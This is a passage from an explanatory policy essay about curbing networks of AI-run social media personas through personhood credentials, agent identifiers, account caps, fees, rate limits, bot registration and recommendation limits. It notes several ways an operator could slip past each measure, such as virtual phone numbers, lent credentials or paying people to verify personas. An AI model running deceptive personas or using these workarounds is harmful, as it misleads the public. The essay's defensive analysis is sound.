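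Credentials could also give issuers a lot of power. An issuer could refuse certain applicants, create fake people for its own use or decide which websites may use its system. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, published code and a choice of issuers. There is also a conflict of interest, because Sam Altman co-founded World and runs OpenAI, whose models help create the demand for proof of humanity. Adler and Hitzig were also at OpenAI when they published their proposal, although their paper endorses no particular system.

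The risk to anonymous speech is less obvious, because a well-designed credential never reveals a name. Some people may stay silent anyway because they don't believe that. Readers may dismiss anyone who refuses to verify, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Someone who keeps one account for work and another for discussing an illness might lose one of them under a strict cap. Allowing each person three accounts that nobody can link would mostly solve this, but anyone lending out their credential could then offer the shoe company three accounts instead of one.

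Agent identifiers raise the same worry more strongly because they can be traced to a name. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identifiers could expose whistleblowers and that leaked records could help attackers choose targets. They recommend limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact real people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services. Social media personas contact real people, so the trials would cover them, but their operators could still opt out.

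### Simpler limits

Networks could also try cheaper measures, such as capping the number of accounts per phone number or payment card, but operators can get virtual versions of both. A monthly fee is harder to avoid but would mainly burden ordinary users. At $5 a month, forty accounts would cost the company $2,400 a year, which is less than it might spend on a single advertisement, while some users could not afford even one.

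Limiting how fast unverified accounts can post works well against spam, and Chan and colleagues similarly suggest giving faster access to agents that carry an identifier. But a persona doesn't need to post quickly. Workers at Russia's Internet Research Agency needed only about five tweets a day from each account, so a limit of ten posts a day would not have affected them. Forty accounts under that limit could still publish 400 posts a day between them.

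Registering the people who run bots would be more useful after something went wrong. Reddit already lets developers register their bots, and a law could penalize operators who don't. Someone would still have to find the company behind the bots, but a prosecutor would then have to prove only that it ran unregistered bots, not that it meant to deceive anyone.

A network could instead let unverified accounts post freely but stop recommending them to strangers. This would hinder a new persona more than a rate limit would, because strangers have to find the persona before it can befriend them. It would also hinder human newcomers who have good reasons not to verify. A company running many personas could still pay a few people to verify the most promising ones.
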